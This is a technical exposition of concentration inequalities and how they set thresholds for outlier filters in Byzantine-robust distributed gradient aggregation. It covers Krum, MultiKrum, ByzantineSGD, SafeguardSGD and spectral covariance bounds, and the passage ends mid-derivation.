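# Concentration bounds for outlier filtering in robust gradient aggregation

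## Why a gradient filter needs a bound on honest variation

Robust gradient aggregation is a family of methods for training a machine-learning model when some of the contributions to the training may be wrong or malicious. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, to reduce a loss that measures the model's errors. The gradient is the vector of slopes of that loss, one per parameter, and shows which way to move each parameter. In large systems, many machines or training examples each contribute a gradient, and the system averages them. An outlier filter first discards gradients that lie suspiciously far from the rest. Honest gradients also differ by chance, so the filter needs a limit on how much they can differ by chance alone. Concentration bounds, a group of results in probability theory, provide that limit.

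### One round of training

The usual training method is stochastic gradient descent. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) describes a round of its distributed form. A server sends the current parameters to all m workers. Each honest worker draws some data, computes an estimate of the gradient and sends it back. The server combines the replies with an aggregation rule and moves the parameters a small step against the result. Honest estimates scatter around the true gradient, the one that unlimited data would give, and equal it on average. Averaging over a batch of data divides the scatter by the square root of the batch size.

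A worker that departs from this procedure is "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing that covers any misbehaviour, from a stalled process to a hostile machine. The server could detect such a worker by having every worker repeat every computation, but that would cancel the saving from distributing the work. The server therefore has to judge the vectors by their values.

With a plain average, one bad vector is enough. Blanchard and colleagues prove that a single Byzantine worker can make the average equal any vector U it likes, by sending

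V_m = m·U − (V₁ + … + V_{m−1}).

Suppose 199 workers report a slope of 1 for some parameter. One more worker can make the average −5 by sending −1,199. A worker can control any weighted sum in this way if its weight is nonzero. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) traces the main vulnerability of standard distributed methods to this fact.

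A value of −1,199 among many ones is easy to reject. A competent adversary would send less extreme values and have several workers push in the same direction. It is then hard to decide how far a value must be from the others before the filter should reject it.

### What the adversary may do

Most of the literature assumes a very strong adversary. In the strong contamination model, which Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) use throughout *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, the adversary inspects all the honest vectors after they are drawn, then replaces up to a fraction ε of them with arbitrary vectors. Su and Xu (2019), in *Securing Distributed Gradient Descent in High Dimensional Statistical Learning*, let the corrupted workers collude and know all the data, the server's program and even its random bits. Their adversary may also corrupt a different set of workers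 in every round. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, give the adversary nearly as much power but keep the server's randomness secret. All these models restrain the adversary through ε, and Su and Xu assume that the server knows an upper limit on it.

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) applies the same model when the contributions come from single training examples, each with its own gradient, instead of separate machines. Corrupting 1 per cent of the emails used to train a spam classifier left several baseline defences with test errors between 13.4 and 20.5 per cent, compared with 3 per cent on clean data. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) points out that someone who plants a false example can influence its gradient but not choose it freely. A malicious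 worker controls every entry of the vector it sends, so a guarantee against such a worker also covers planted examples.

In a simple example, 20 of 200 workers are corrupted, so ε = 0.1. The noise of each of the 180 honest workers is independent and has variance σ² in every direction. The model has either 20 parameters or a million, which is still modest, since Lee and colleagues put modern neural networks above 2³⁰ parameters, or about a billion. Real workers may also hold different kinds of data, but this example leaves out the variation that would add. All figures for the example below are calculated from these assumptions, not measured.

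### Mean, covariance and spectral norm

The mean of a set of gradients is their entry-by-entry average. Their spread is harder to summarise because gradients can vary widely in one direction and hardly at all in another. The sample covariance matrix Σ describes the spread in every direction, since the variance of the gradients along any unit vector v is vᵀΣv.

The four gradients (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have mean zero. Their variance is (9 + 9)/4 = 4.5 along the horizontal axis, 0.5 along the vertical axis and 2.5 along the diagonal. The largest variance in any direction, here 4.5, is the spectral norm of the covariance matrix, also known as its top eigenvalue. The sum of the variances along the two axes, here 5, is the trace, which equals the average squared distance from the mean.

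In high dimensions, the trace of the covariance can be much larger than its spectral norm. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the spectral norm is σ² regardless of the number of parameters d, but the trace is dσ². With a million parameters, a typical honest gradient therefore lies 1,000σ from the true one, although it deviates by only about σ along any direction fixed in advance.

### How rarely honest noise is large

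Variance alone does not settle how often an honest worker sends something extreme. Three assumptions are common, each weaker than the one before.

Sub-Gaussian noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. All bounded noise is sub-Gaussian, such as a coin flip scored as +1 or −1. Sub-exponential noise may have heavier tails, which shrink like those of an exponential distribution. It arises even in linear regression, where the gradient of one example is its input multiplied by its prediction error, because the product of two sub-Gaussian quantities is in general only sub-exponential. Su and Xu designed their analysis around sub-exponential noise for this reason. Bounded variance requires only a finite σ², so it allows noise whose chance of exceeding t shrinks only like 1/t³. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) assumes only bounded variance about the size of the noise,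 along with independence and gradients that are correct on average.

The practical difference is large. The table shows how often a single number falls more than six standard deviations from its mean, and how many of 180 honest numbers we should expect to fall that far. K is a constant that sets the scale of the noise.

| Assumption | Chance of a deviation beyond t is at most | Case | Chance beyond six standard deviations | Expected among 180 |
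|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian | 2·exp(−t²/K²) | normal distribution | 2 in a billion | 0.0000004 |
| Sub-exponential | 2·exp(−t/K) | exponential distribution | 9 in 10,000 | 0.16 |
| Bounded variance | σ²/t² | worst case | 1 in 36 | 5 |

A value six standard deviations from the mean is close to proof of tampering if honest values follow a normal distribution. But if the server can assume only bounded variance, five honest workers might each send such a value in the same round.

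### What a concentration bound states

Under a concentration bound, a random quantity lies within distance r of its expected value, except with probability at most p. Vershynin, in his textbook on high-dimensional probability, introduces the idea by asking how likely N tosses of a fair coin are to give at least three quarters heads. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, gives a probability of at most 4/N. Hoeffding's inequality, which also uses the fact that each toss is bounded, gives at most exp(−N/8). For 200 tosses, both bounds are correct, but Chebyshev's is 2 per cent, which is too cautious to be useful, while Hoeffding's is about 1 in 70 billion.

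A server with 200 workers needs a bound that holds exactly at that N, as concentration bounds do. The central limit theorem gives only a normal approximation for averages, and its error can be of order 1/√N. For 200 tosses that is about 0.07, too large an error for estimating a probability of one in billions.

The same gap appears for averages. If N independent values have variance σ², Chebyshev's inequality puts their average within 10σ/√N of the true mean with at least 99 per cent probability. If the values are normal, 3σ/√N is enough. For one parameter and 180 honest workers, these bounds are 0.75σ and 0.22σ. Unless there are grounds to assume normality, the server has to tolerate an honest average more than three times as far from the true mean.

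### Sampling error and bias

The aggregate can differ from the true gradient for two reasons. The first is sampling error, which is the difference between the honest workers' average and the true gradient. It arises because the workers saw limited data, so it exists even without an adversary. The second is bias, which is the difference between the aggregate and the honest average. It arises because the filter let in corrupted vectors or threw out honest ones.

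With the 200 workers, sampling error has a typical size of σ√(d/180), which is 0.33σ for d = 20 parameters and 75σ for a million. No filter can reduce this error, so making it smaller requires more data or more workers.

Bias depends on the aggregation rule. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) uses a common definition, in which a rule is (f, κ)-robust if, with f corrupted vectors, the squared distance between its output and the honest average is at most κ times the average squared distance of the honest vectors from their mean. If the honest vectors are all identical, this bound is zero, so the adversary cannot bias the output. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) explains that identical vectors are trivial to identify when they are in the majority.

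*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* cites f/(m − 2f) as the lower limit on κ, which is 20/160 = 0.125 for the 200 workers. This definition measures honest spread by the trace, dσ², so the smallest bias bound any rule can guarantee is 1.6σ with 20 parameters and 354σ with a million. The actual bias in a given round may be smaller. Much of the guaranteed bound's size comes from using the trace. Lee and colleagues instead bound the bias by β√‖Σ‖, where ‖Σ‖ is the spectral norm of the honest sample covariance and β is a factor that depends on the rule. According to *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026), this change can improve the bound by a factor of up to √d when honest noise is nearly equal in all directions. The million-parameter model cannot get the full improvement, because the 180 honest gradients vary around their mean in at most 179 directions, so their sample covariance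 is far from equal across all million.

The main theorem in *Sever* requires the honest gradients to have variance of at most σ² in every direction and, separately, their average to lie within σ√ε of the true gradient. For ε = 0.1, that limit is 0.32σ, which the typical sampling error with 20 parameters, 0.33σ, slightly exceeds. With a million parameters, the error is more than 200 times the limit. The theorem then applies only with a much larger σ, which weakens its conclusion correspondingly.

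### A shifted mean leaves a trace in the variance

A filter can measure variance, but it can't measure bias directly because it can't identify which vectors are honest. The two are linked, and in one dimension the derivation takes a few lines.

Let a fraction 1 − ε of the values be honest, with mean μ and variance s². Put the remaining fraction ε at a single point μ + D. The overall mean becomes

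(1 − ε)μ + ε(μ + D) = μ + εD,

so the adversary has moved it by εD. The honest group now sits εD below the new mean and the corrupted group (1 − ε)D above it. Their separation contributes

(1 − ε)(εD)² + ε((1 − ε)D)² = ε(1 − ε)D²

to the variance. The honest values' own scatter contributes (1 − ε)s², a little less than before because there are fewer of them. If the corrupted values scatter among themselves, that only adds more, so bunching them is the stealthiest choice. Diakonikolas and Kane use the matrix form of this identity for many dimensions.

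The shift in the mean is δ = εD, so the separation term equals δ²(1 − ε)/ε. For a given shift, this term grows as ε shrinks, because fewer corrupted values must lie farther out to move the mean by the same amount. With 20 corrupted workers out of 200, the term is 9δ². Shifting the mean by σ then requires corrupted values at distance 10σ, which raises the variance from σ² to 9.9σ². Shifting it by 0.1σ requires values only at distance σ and leaves a total variance of 0.99σ², slightly below the honest variance, so the variance does not reveal the shift.

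With many parameters, the same calculation applies to the gradients' components along the direction in which the mean is displaced. A spectral filter relies on this when it removes vectors that lie far out along the direction of greatest variance.

### Two mistakes

Suppose the server monitors the variance of one parameter and starts rejecting values when the variance exceeds a threshold. Even with no adversary, the sample variance of 200 normal values fluctuates by about 0.1σ² around σ², so a threshold of exactly σ² would raise a false alarm in nearly half of all clean rounds. At a threshold of 1.3σ², false alarms are rare, but an adversary can shift the mean by 0.21σ without triggering the filter, according to the formula above, if the honest values have their expected variance. The undetected shift grows to 0.35σ at a threshold of 2σ² and to about σ at 10σ².

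A low threshold rejects some honest gradients. Some of this loss is unavoidable, as Diakonikolas and Kane note, because a filter cannot guarantee that it removes only outliers, only that it removes more outliers than honest points. Losing 20 honest workers at random would raise the sampling error by just 6 per cent, but losing them all from one side is worse. Dropping the lowest tenth of a set of normal values raises the average of the rest by about 0.2σ, as much as the adversary gains under the 1.3σ² threshold.

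Each of these thresholds is a multiple of σ², so the server cannot set them without some knowledge of σ. Choudhary and colleagues note that no aggregator can guarantee a small bias without an upper bound on the honest variance. Diakonikolas and Kane give an extreme example of what goes wrong when the honest distribution is unrestricted. In it, a fraction ε of the honest values equal the true mean exactly, and no other value occurs more than once. Without corruption, the mean is easy to find because it is the only value that repeats. An adversary who replaces exactly those values removes all information about the mean.

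## Thresholds on the distance of single gradients

The simplest outlier filter picks a centre and rejects every gradient farther than a fixed distance from it. The centre has to be robust, meaning that a minority of corrupted gradients cannot move it far, as with the coordinate-wise median. The cut-off distance should be just large enough that the filter almost never rejects an honest gradient.

### Cut-offs for one parameter

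Suppose the model has a single parameter and each honest worker averages the gradients of N training examples. The examples have standard deviation s and never differ from their mean by more than M. Three standard inequalities give a distance t that the worker's average exceeds with probability at most p (log is the natural logarithm):

- Chebyshev: t = s/√(Np)
- Hoeffding: t = M·√(2 log(2/p)/N)
- Bernstein: t = s·√(2 log(2/p)/N) + 2M·log(2/p)/(3N)

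Bernstein's inequality uses both the variance and the limit M. The term containing M shrinks faster than the variance term as N grows, so with large batches the cut-off depends almost entirely on the variance, even if a few examples could be extreme.

All 180 honest workers should pass the filter together with probability at least 99 per cent. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of them fails is at most the sum of their individual chances of failing, whether or not the failures are independent. It is therefore enough for each worker to fail with probability at most 0.01/180, or 1 in 18,000.

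If N = 100 and M = 10s, a worker's average has standard deviation σ = s/10. The cut-offs are then 134σ from Chebyshev, 46σ from Hoeffding and 12σ from Bernstein, while 4σ would be enough if the noise were normal. Chebyshev's cut-off is useless here, because no average can lie more than M = 100σ from its mean. Most of its size comes from the union bound over 180 workers, since Chebyshev gives only 10σ for a single worker. The union bound raises Bernstein's cut-off only from 7σ to 12σ, because p enters its formula only through a logarithm.

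### The length of honest noise

With d parameters, the distance from the centre is the length of a vector. If the noise is normal with variance σ² in every direction, its squared length is a sum of d squared normal values and averages dσ². A standard bound, due to Laurent and Massart, states that the squared length exceeds

σ²·(d + 2√(dx) + 2x)

with probability at most e^(−x). For 180 workers and 99 per cent confidence, x = log 18,000 ≈ 9.8. If the centre is exactly the true gradient, the cut-off is 8.2σ with 20 parameters and 1,003σ with a million.

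An adversary who knows the cut-off can place all 20 corrupted vectors just inside it, in the same direction. They make up a tenth of the total, so they move the mean by a tenth of the cut-off. The table also covers the case where the server can assume only bounded variance. It then has to apply Markov's inequality to the squared length, which gives a cut-off of σ√(18,000d).

| Honest noise | Parameters | Cut-off | Undetected shift of the mean |
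|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20 | 8.2σ | 0.8σ |
| Normal | 1,000,000 | 1,003σ | 100σ |
| Bounded variance | 20 | 600σ | 60σ |
| Bounded variance | 1,000,000 | 134,000σ | 13,400σ |

A tighter cut-off does not help in the million-parameter case. The lengths of honest noise vectors cluster around 1,000σ, with a standard deviation of only 0.7σ, so a cut-off of 1,000σ would reject about half of the honest workers. It would reject none of the corrupted workers, which could move their gradients 3σ closer with almost no loss of influence. The corrupted workers would then be 20 of about 110 remaining workers and would shift the mean by about 180σ.

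The shift of 100σ is much worse than the sampling error, even though that error is 75σ with a million parameters, because sampling error spreads over all directions and changes from round to round. Along the direction the adversary chose, the sampling error is typically 0.07σ, less than a thousandth of the shift. A distance threshold has to allow for the combined noise from every direction, and a corrupted vector can use that whole allowance in one direction. The undetected shift is therefore about εσ√d, however good the concentration bound. The same 20 vectors would raise the variance along their direction from σ² to about 90,000σ², so a bound on the covariance can detect them even though a bound on length cannot.

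### Krum and its variance condition

In practice the server does not have the true gradient, and it may not have σ. Blanchard and colleagues propose Krum, an aggregation rule that needs neither. It scores each of the m vectors by summing its squared distances to its m − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where f is the number of corrupted workers, and returns the vector with the lowest score. With 200 workers, 20 of them corrupted, each score covers 178 neighbours.

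Krum's score must leave out the farthest vectors. If it included all distances, 19 corrupted workers could send remote vectors that pull the overall mean away, and a twentieth could send that mean. Krum would then select the twentieth worker's vector, because the mean minimizes the sum of squared distances. With the farthest vectors left out, Krum can still select a corrupted vector, but only one whose score is no higher than any honest vector's. This bounds its distance from the true gradient in terms of the distances between honest vectors.

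Krum's guarantee applies if 2f + 2 < m and the true gradient g is long enough compared with the noise:

η·√d·σ < ‖g‖, where η² = 2·(m − f + [f(m − f − 2) + f²(m − f − 1)]/(m − 2f − 2)).

Under this condition, Krum's output points on average in a direction that reduces the loss. For 200 workers with 20 corrupted, η is about 36, so the gradient must be longer than 162σ with 20 parameters and 36,000σ with a million. Larger batches reduce σ, but slowly. With a million parameters, the typical noise is 1,000σ long, and if the gradient is the same length, each worker would have to process about 1,300 times as much data per round to meet the condition. The gradient also shrinks towards zero as training approaches a minimum, so any fixed batch size eventually becomes too small.

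*Cronus* (2019) describes an attack by El Mhamdi and colleagues that exploits how distances between honest gradients grow with dimension. The corrupted workers send the honest average with one entry changed by a large amount h. Their squared distance to a typical honest gradient is dσ² + h², compared with 2dσ² between two honest gradients. If all 20 send the same vector, the million-parameter server would select it for any h up to about 1,100σ. An honest vector is about as far from the true gradient overall, but its error in each entry is only about σ.

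El Mhamdi and colleagues' remedy, Bulyan, uses Krum repeatedly to select m − 2f − 2 vectors, then averages only the values nearest the median in each entry, which blocks a single extreme entry. However, *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives Bulyan the same requirement as Krum, with the same constant, so the proven condition is no easier to meet.

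### What the MultiKrum analysis changes

Krum discards all but one vector, so even without an adversary its output is as noisy as a single worker's gradient. MultiKrum averages the q vectors with the lowest scores. Practitioners generally prefer MultiKrum, but it had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

The measure of robustness is κ*, the smallest κ for which a rule satisfies the (f, κ) definition of bias given earlier. The proof uses the fact that any vector's m − f nearest vectors, counting itself, must include at least m − 2f honest ones. A vector with a low score must therefore lie near many honest vectors, which limits its distance from their mean. MultiKrum gains further robustness by averaging q selected vectors, since at most f of them are corrupted and averaging dilutes their effect. When f is small compared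 with m, this improves the upper bound only if q exceeds about 17 per cent of the workers.

For the 200 workers, the formulas give the following values. The last two columns turn the upper bound into a limit on the bias.

| Rule | Lower bound on κ* | Upper bound on κ* | Bias limit, 20 parameters | Bias limit, a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.2 | 6.6 | 11σ | 2,560σ |
| MultiKrum, q = 180 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 7σ | 1,620σ |

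The new upper bound for Krum is only slightly better than the 6.75 from a 2023 analysis. The lower bound changed more, rising from 0.125 to 1.2. Because 0.125 is the lower bound for any rule, earlier results left open the possibility that Krum was close to optimal, which Bareilles and colleagues rule out. The upper bounds improve much more on the original condition, reducing the factor in front of √d·σ from 36 to 2.6 for Krum and 1.6 for MultiKrum.

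The factor √d remains because κ* multiplies the total honest variance. These limits exceed the 100σ of the simple distance filter because they hold for every arrangement of honest vectors, whereas the 100σ relies on normal noise and a known centre.

### Adding up gradients over rounds

All these rules test each round separately, so a corrupted worker can stay just inside the limit throughout training. Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, instead add up each worker's gradients over time. Suppose a worker adds 0.5σ to one parameter's slope in every round, which is too little to detect in any single round. After 100 rounds its additions total 50σ, while an honest worker's accumulated noise is typically 10σ because honest errors partly cancel. A persistent deviation grows in proportion to the number of rounds and honest noise only with the square root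 of that number, so the deviation eventually stands out, however small it is.

Their algorithm, ByzantineSGD, assumes that the loss F is convex, or bowl-shaped, and that its minimum x* lies within distance R of the starting point x₁. It also assumes that a gradient from an honest worker never differs from the true gradient by more than M. In round t the server sends out the parameters x_t, receives a gradient g_{t,i} from each worker i, and proceeds as follows.

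1. It updates two running totals for each worker: the vector B_i = Σ g_{s,i} and the number A_i = Σ ⟨g_{s,i}, x_s − x₁⟩, summed over all rounds s so far. The brackets denote the inner product.
2. It finds a centre for each quantity. A_med is the ordinary median of the A_i. B_med is any B_i that lies within a threshold τ_B of more than half of the workers' totals. For the current gradients, the centre is any one that lies within 2M of more than half of them.
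3. It permanently removes every worker whose A_i is more than τ_A from A_med, whose B_i is more than τ_B from B_med, or whose current gradient is more than 4M from its centre.
4. It sums the remaining gradients, divides by m and takes a step, staying within distance R of x₁.

The totals A_i and B_i come from the convergence proof, where worker i's contribution to the error is the sum of ⟨g_{t,i} − ∇F(x_t), x_t − x*⟩ over the rounds. The server cannot compute this sum because it knows neither ∇F nor x*. But x_t − x* equals (x_t − x₁) + (x₁ − x*). The first part gives exactly the error in A_i, and the second gives at most R times the error in B_i. A worker whose deviations cancel out in B_i can still do harm by timing them to match the position of x_t, and the server can detect this through A_i.

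### The martingale bound behind the thresholds

The rounds are not independent, because each x_t depends on earlier gradients. Given everything that came before, however, an honest worker's next error still averages zero. A running sum of such errors is a martingale, and an inequality that Pinelis proved in 1994 applies to it. If no error is longer than M, then after t rounds

‖X₁ + … + X_t‖ ≤ M·√(2t·log(2/q))

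with probability at least 1 − q. The dimension does not appear. To cover every worker in every round, Alistarh and colleagues set q = p/(8mT), where T is the total number of rounds and p the overall chance of failure. The logarithm becomes C = log(16mT/p), and every honest B_i stays within 2M√(tC) of the sum of the true gradients. Any two honest totals are then at most 4M√(tC) apart, which leads to

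τ_B = 4M√(TC) and τ_A = 4RM√(TC).

τ_B seems too small by a factor of two when B_med belongs to a corrupted worker, which can happen as long as B_med lies within τ_B of a majority of the workers' totals. That majority includes at least one honest worker, but another honest worker's total may be up to τ_B away from that worker's, so by the triangle inequality an honest total can be up to 2τ_B from B_med. Doubling the removal threshold fixes this and changes the convergence rate only by a constant.

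With 200 workers, 10,000 rounds and p = 0.01, τ_B is about 1,870M, so a corrupted worker can deviate from the median by an average of 0.19M per round without being removed. Over a million rounds, this average falls to 0.02M per round. The allowed deviation still grows with dimension, because M limits the length of the noise and is therefore about 1,000σ for a million parameters. If each of the 20 corrupted workers deviates by an average of 0.02M, they can still shift the mean by about 2σ, compared with 100σ under a single-round distance filter.

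### The convergence rate

If the slope of F changes at a rate of at most L, ByzantineSGD reaches an average point x̄ with

F(x̄) − F(x*) = O(LR²/T + RM√C/√(mT) + εRM√C/√T).

The first term is the error of gradient descent without noise, and the second comes from ordinary sampling noise. Corruption adds only the third term, which shrinks as T grows. The error therefore tends to zero even though a tenth of the workers stay corrupted throughout, because the corruption is confined to particular workers, whose records lengthen with every round. Alistarh and colleagues contrast this with corruption spread across the data, where some error remains no matter how many samples the server collects.

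Ignoring logarithms and constants, the number of rounds needed for a small target error γ is proportional to (1/m + ε²)/γ². For the 200 workers, 1/m is 0.005 and ε² is 0.01, so corruption triples the number of rounds. One honest worker alone would need about 67 times as many rounds as the 200 workers do with corruption. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid the ε² term, even with one parameter.

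A server could also obtain precise gradients within each round by having every worker average about 1/γ² examples. Over the 1/γ rounds that gradient descent needs, this takes on the order of 1/γ³ examples per worker. ByzantineSGD uses one example per worker per round and gets its precision from the accumulated history.

### SafeguardSGD and non-convex training

The argument for A_i fails for neural networks because their loss is not convex. Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) report in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* that a simple attack on an image classifier made ByzantineSGD expel most honest workers, diverge or settle on a very poor solution. Their replacement, SafeguardSGD, keeps two running sums of each worker's gradients, one over a window of T₀ rounds and one over a longer window of T₁ rounds, and resets each sum to zero when its window ends. The thresholds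 grow like √T₀ and √T₁, up to logarithmic factors, and the server removes a worker if either sum is more than twice its threshold from the median.

The proof needs the windows because it has no fixed x* to refer to. It approximates the gradient at the current point by the gradient at the start of the window plus a term proportional to the distance moved since then. That distance comes partly from the workers' past errors, so limiting their sum also limits the harm they do. The approximation holds only while the parameters stay close to where the window began, which restricts T₀ to about one divided by the step size. The longer window covers the time training needs to leave a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. SafeguardSGD also adds a little random noise to each step to help training leave such points.

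SafeguardSGD needs a number of rounds proportional to (1/m + ε²)/γ⁴ to reach a gradient of length at most γ, with the same dependence on corruption as in the convex case. Guaranteeing an approximate local minimum multiplies this by d. The main analysis, like that of ByzantineSGD, assumes that honest noise has a fixed maximum length, although Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that sub-Gaussian tails on its length would suffice.

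They tested SafeguardSGD on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with 4 of 10 workers corrupted. Training on honest gradients alone reached 91.7 per cent accuracy. In one attack, the corrupted workers shifted the mean by 0.3 standard deviations every round, too little to stand out in any single round. SafeguardSGD removed all four and kept its accuracy, while Krum and two median-based rules fell to about 22 per cent. Four corrupted workers out of ten is more than Krum is designed to tolerate, but Krum did no better with three.

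An attack designed for SafeguardSGD was more successful. The corrupted workers sent the true gradient reversed and scaled by 0.6, which kept them just inside the thresholds. The server caught none of them, and accuracy fell to 89.3 per cent. At a scale of 0.7, the server caught some of them and accuracy did not fall. These results depend on well-chosen thresholds, which the experimenters set by running the task beforehand on a worker known to be honest. A server without such a worker has to estimate the variance of honest gradients in some other way.

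Both algorithms also require the same workers to stay corrupted throughout. Su and Xu's adversary can switch workers between rounds, so it could spread its deviations across workers and keep each worker's total too small to look suspicious. Switching does not affect Krum and other single-round rules. SafeguardSGD can tolerate some switching if it readmits every worker at the end of each long window, and with this modification it still performed well under the 0.3-standard-deviation attack in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

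## How far the covariance of honest gradients strays

A spectral filter uses the top eigenvalue of the sample covariance to detect coordinated corruption. The right threshold depends on how large that eigenvalue can become when every gradient is honest.

Let n be the number of honest gradients, 180 in the example. From here on, Σ is the true covariance of the honest noise and Σ̂ is the sample covariance, centered at the true gradient. Centering at the honest average instead can only lower the variances, so the upper bounds below still hold.

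### Normal noise

If the noise is normal with variance σ² in every direction, the top eigenvalue of Σ̂ is at most

σ²·(1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)²

except with probability at most exp(−t²/2). This is a classical result, usually credited to Davidson and Szarek. With t = 3 the chance of an excess is 1.1 per cent, and the limit is 2.4σ² for 20 parameters and 5,740σ² for a million.

The proof puts the n deviations side by side as the columns of a matrix A. The top eigenvalue is then ‖A‖²/n, where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. Gordon's comparison inequality shows that the average of ‖A‖ is at most σ(√n + √d). Changing the entries of A by a total Euclidean distance s changes ‖A‖ by at most s. Any function of independent normal variables with this property exceeds its average by more than tσ with probability at most exp(−t²/2). This bound doesn't depend on the number of variables,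 so adding parameters raises the typical value of ‖A‖ without making it less predictable.

The limit for a million parameters is several thousand times the true variance σ² because each honest deviation is about 1,000σ long and nearly perpendicular to all the others. Each one alone adds 1,000,000σ²/180, or about 5,600σ², to the variance along its own direction. A matching lower bound puts the smallest of the 180 nonzero eigenvalues above 5,370σ² with the same confidence. The sample covariance therefore overstates the variance by a factor of several thousand in the 180 directions that the sample spans, and has zero variance in directions perpendicular to them. This overstatement is predictable, and the limit is still far below the 90,000σ² that 20 aligned vectors at the distance cut-off would produce.

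### Covering the directions

Gordon's inequality applies only to normal noise, but a covering argument works more generally. The variance along one fixed direction is easy to bound because it is an average of n independent squares. The top eigenvalue is harder to bound because it is the maximum variance over infinitely many directions, and the maximizing direction isn't known in advance. The covering argument reduces these directions to a finite list.

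1. Choose unit vectors such that every unit vector lies within distance 1/4 of one of them. At most 9^d are enough.
2. Let B = Σ̂ − Σ. Moving from any direction v to the nearest listed direction u changes vᵀBv by at most ‖B‖/2. It follows that ‖B‖ is at most twice the largest value of |uᵀBu| on the list.
3. Bound |uᵀBu| for a single u. If the noise is sub-Gaussian, a version of Bernstein's inequality gives a probability of at most 2·exp(−cn·min(x, x²)) that it exceeds xσ², for some constant c.
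4. Add up the failure probabilities for the whole list by the union bound.

The list is enormous, but its size enters the result only through its logarithm, which is 2.2d. Koltchinskii and Lounici (2014), in *Concentration Inequalities and Moment Bounds for Sample Covariance Operators*, give the outcome in the form

‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ ≤ C·‖Σ‖·max(√(d/n), d/n, √(t/n), t/n)

with probability at least 1 − e^(−t), where C is an unspecified constant. The covariance therefore settles down once n is well above d.

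For 20 parameters, the list has about 10¹⁹ directions. To keep the total risk at 1 per cent, the probability of failure in each direction must be at most about 10⁻²¹. For normal noise, this gives a limit of 4.2σ², compared with 2.4σ² from the sharper proof. The covering argument's limit is looser by a factor of about two here, a modest loss for a method that works for many kinds of noise.

A union bound can also cover subsets of workers. This is useful because a filter removes some honest gradients, and a limit on all 180 together only loosely constrains those it removes or keeps. If the server knows only that the overall variance is at most σ², any 18 of the 180 might have a variance of 10σ² along some direction, with the rest having none. With normal noise, however, even the most extreme tenth of the values along a fixed direction has a mean square of only about 4.4σ².

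The University of Washington's *Stronger spectral signatures for Gaussian datasets* (2025), a set of lecture notes, extends this to all directions and all subsets at once. For normal noise with σ² = 1, the covariance of any fraction ε of the sample differs from the true one by at most a constant times

log(1/ε) + (d + log(1/δ))/(εn)

except with probability δ. There are about 10²⁴ ways to choose 18 workers out of 180, and the number of choices grows exponentially with n. That growth cancels part of the benefit of more workers, so the log(1/ε) term remains however large the sample becomes.

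### Effective rank

The covering argument treats all d directions alike, including those in which honest gradients barely vary. The effective rank

r = tr Σ/‖Σ‖

corrects for this. It equals d when the noise has the same variance in every direction and is close to 1 when a single direction dominates. For the four gradients in the earlier example, with variances of 4.5 and 0.5 along the two axes, it is 5/4.5, or about 1.1.

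Koltchinskii and Lounici prove that the expected size of ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ is at most a constant times

‖Σ‖·max(√(r/n), r/n)

for sub-Gaussian noise. For normal noise they also prove a lower bound of the same form, so nothing better than a constant factor remains to be gained. An earlier bound by Lounici already used the effective rank but multiplied it by log d and, in one term, by log n as well. For a million parameters and 180 workers, those two factors together come to about 70.

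Generic chaining, a finer version of covering, removes the logarithms. The proof replaces the single list of directions with a sequence of lists, each finer than the last, and reaches any direction through a chain of smaller and smaller steps. The finer lists contain far more directions, but their steps are so short that each needs only a small allowance. A theorem of Talagrand shows that the allowances add up to at most a constant times the average length of a normal vector with covariance Σ. That length is about √(tr Σ), which can be much smaller than √(d‖Σ‖).

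Koltchinskii and Lounici don't specify their constants, so their result is hard to use as a threshold. But Wainwright shows in his textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* that, for normal noise, the bound with exact constants still holds when r replaces d and ‖Σ‖ replaces σ². If the million-parameter model had a top variance of σ² but a total variance of only 20σ², its limit would be 2.4σ², the same as for the 20-parameter model.

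A lower effective rank does not always lower the limit, because r = tr Σ/‖Σ‖ also falls when the largest variance rises. Suppose the noise in the million-parameter model has variance σ² in every direction except one, where the variance rises to 10,000σ². The effective rank drops from a million to 101, yet the limit rises from 5,740σ² to about 38,900σ². The top eigenvalue is of order ‖Σ‖ + tr Σ/n, so the limit is low only if both the largest variance and the total variance are low.

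The effective rank r also determines how much a server gains by measuring honest spread with the spectral norm instead of the trace. Its bias bound shrinks by a factor of √r, because r is the ratio of the trace to the spectral norm. This factor approaches the √d of *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* only when the noise is nearly equal in all directions. With an effective rank of 4, the bound shrinks only by a factor of about 2.

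### Matrix Bernstein

A server may know a limit M on the length of each honest deviation, for example because workers clip their gradients, and nothing else about the shape of the noise. Such noise can be far from normal, since a gradient may put its entire length into one direction. Tropp's matrix Bernstein inequality covers this case. For independent symmetric d × d matrices Z₁, …, Z_n that average zero and have norm at most R,

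P(‖Z₁ + … + Z_n‖ ≥ x) ≤ 2d·exp(−(x²/2)/(V + Rx/3)),

where V is the norm of the sum of the expected squares E[Z_i²]. The proof extends the usual method for sums of numbers, which bounds the average of an exponential. For matrices it bounds the sum of the exponentials of all d eigenvalues, and this is where the factor d comes from.

To apply it, let Z_i be the outer product of worker i's deviation with itself, minus Σ. Then R is at most M² and V at most nM²‖Σ‖. Solving for x shows that, except with probability p,

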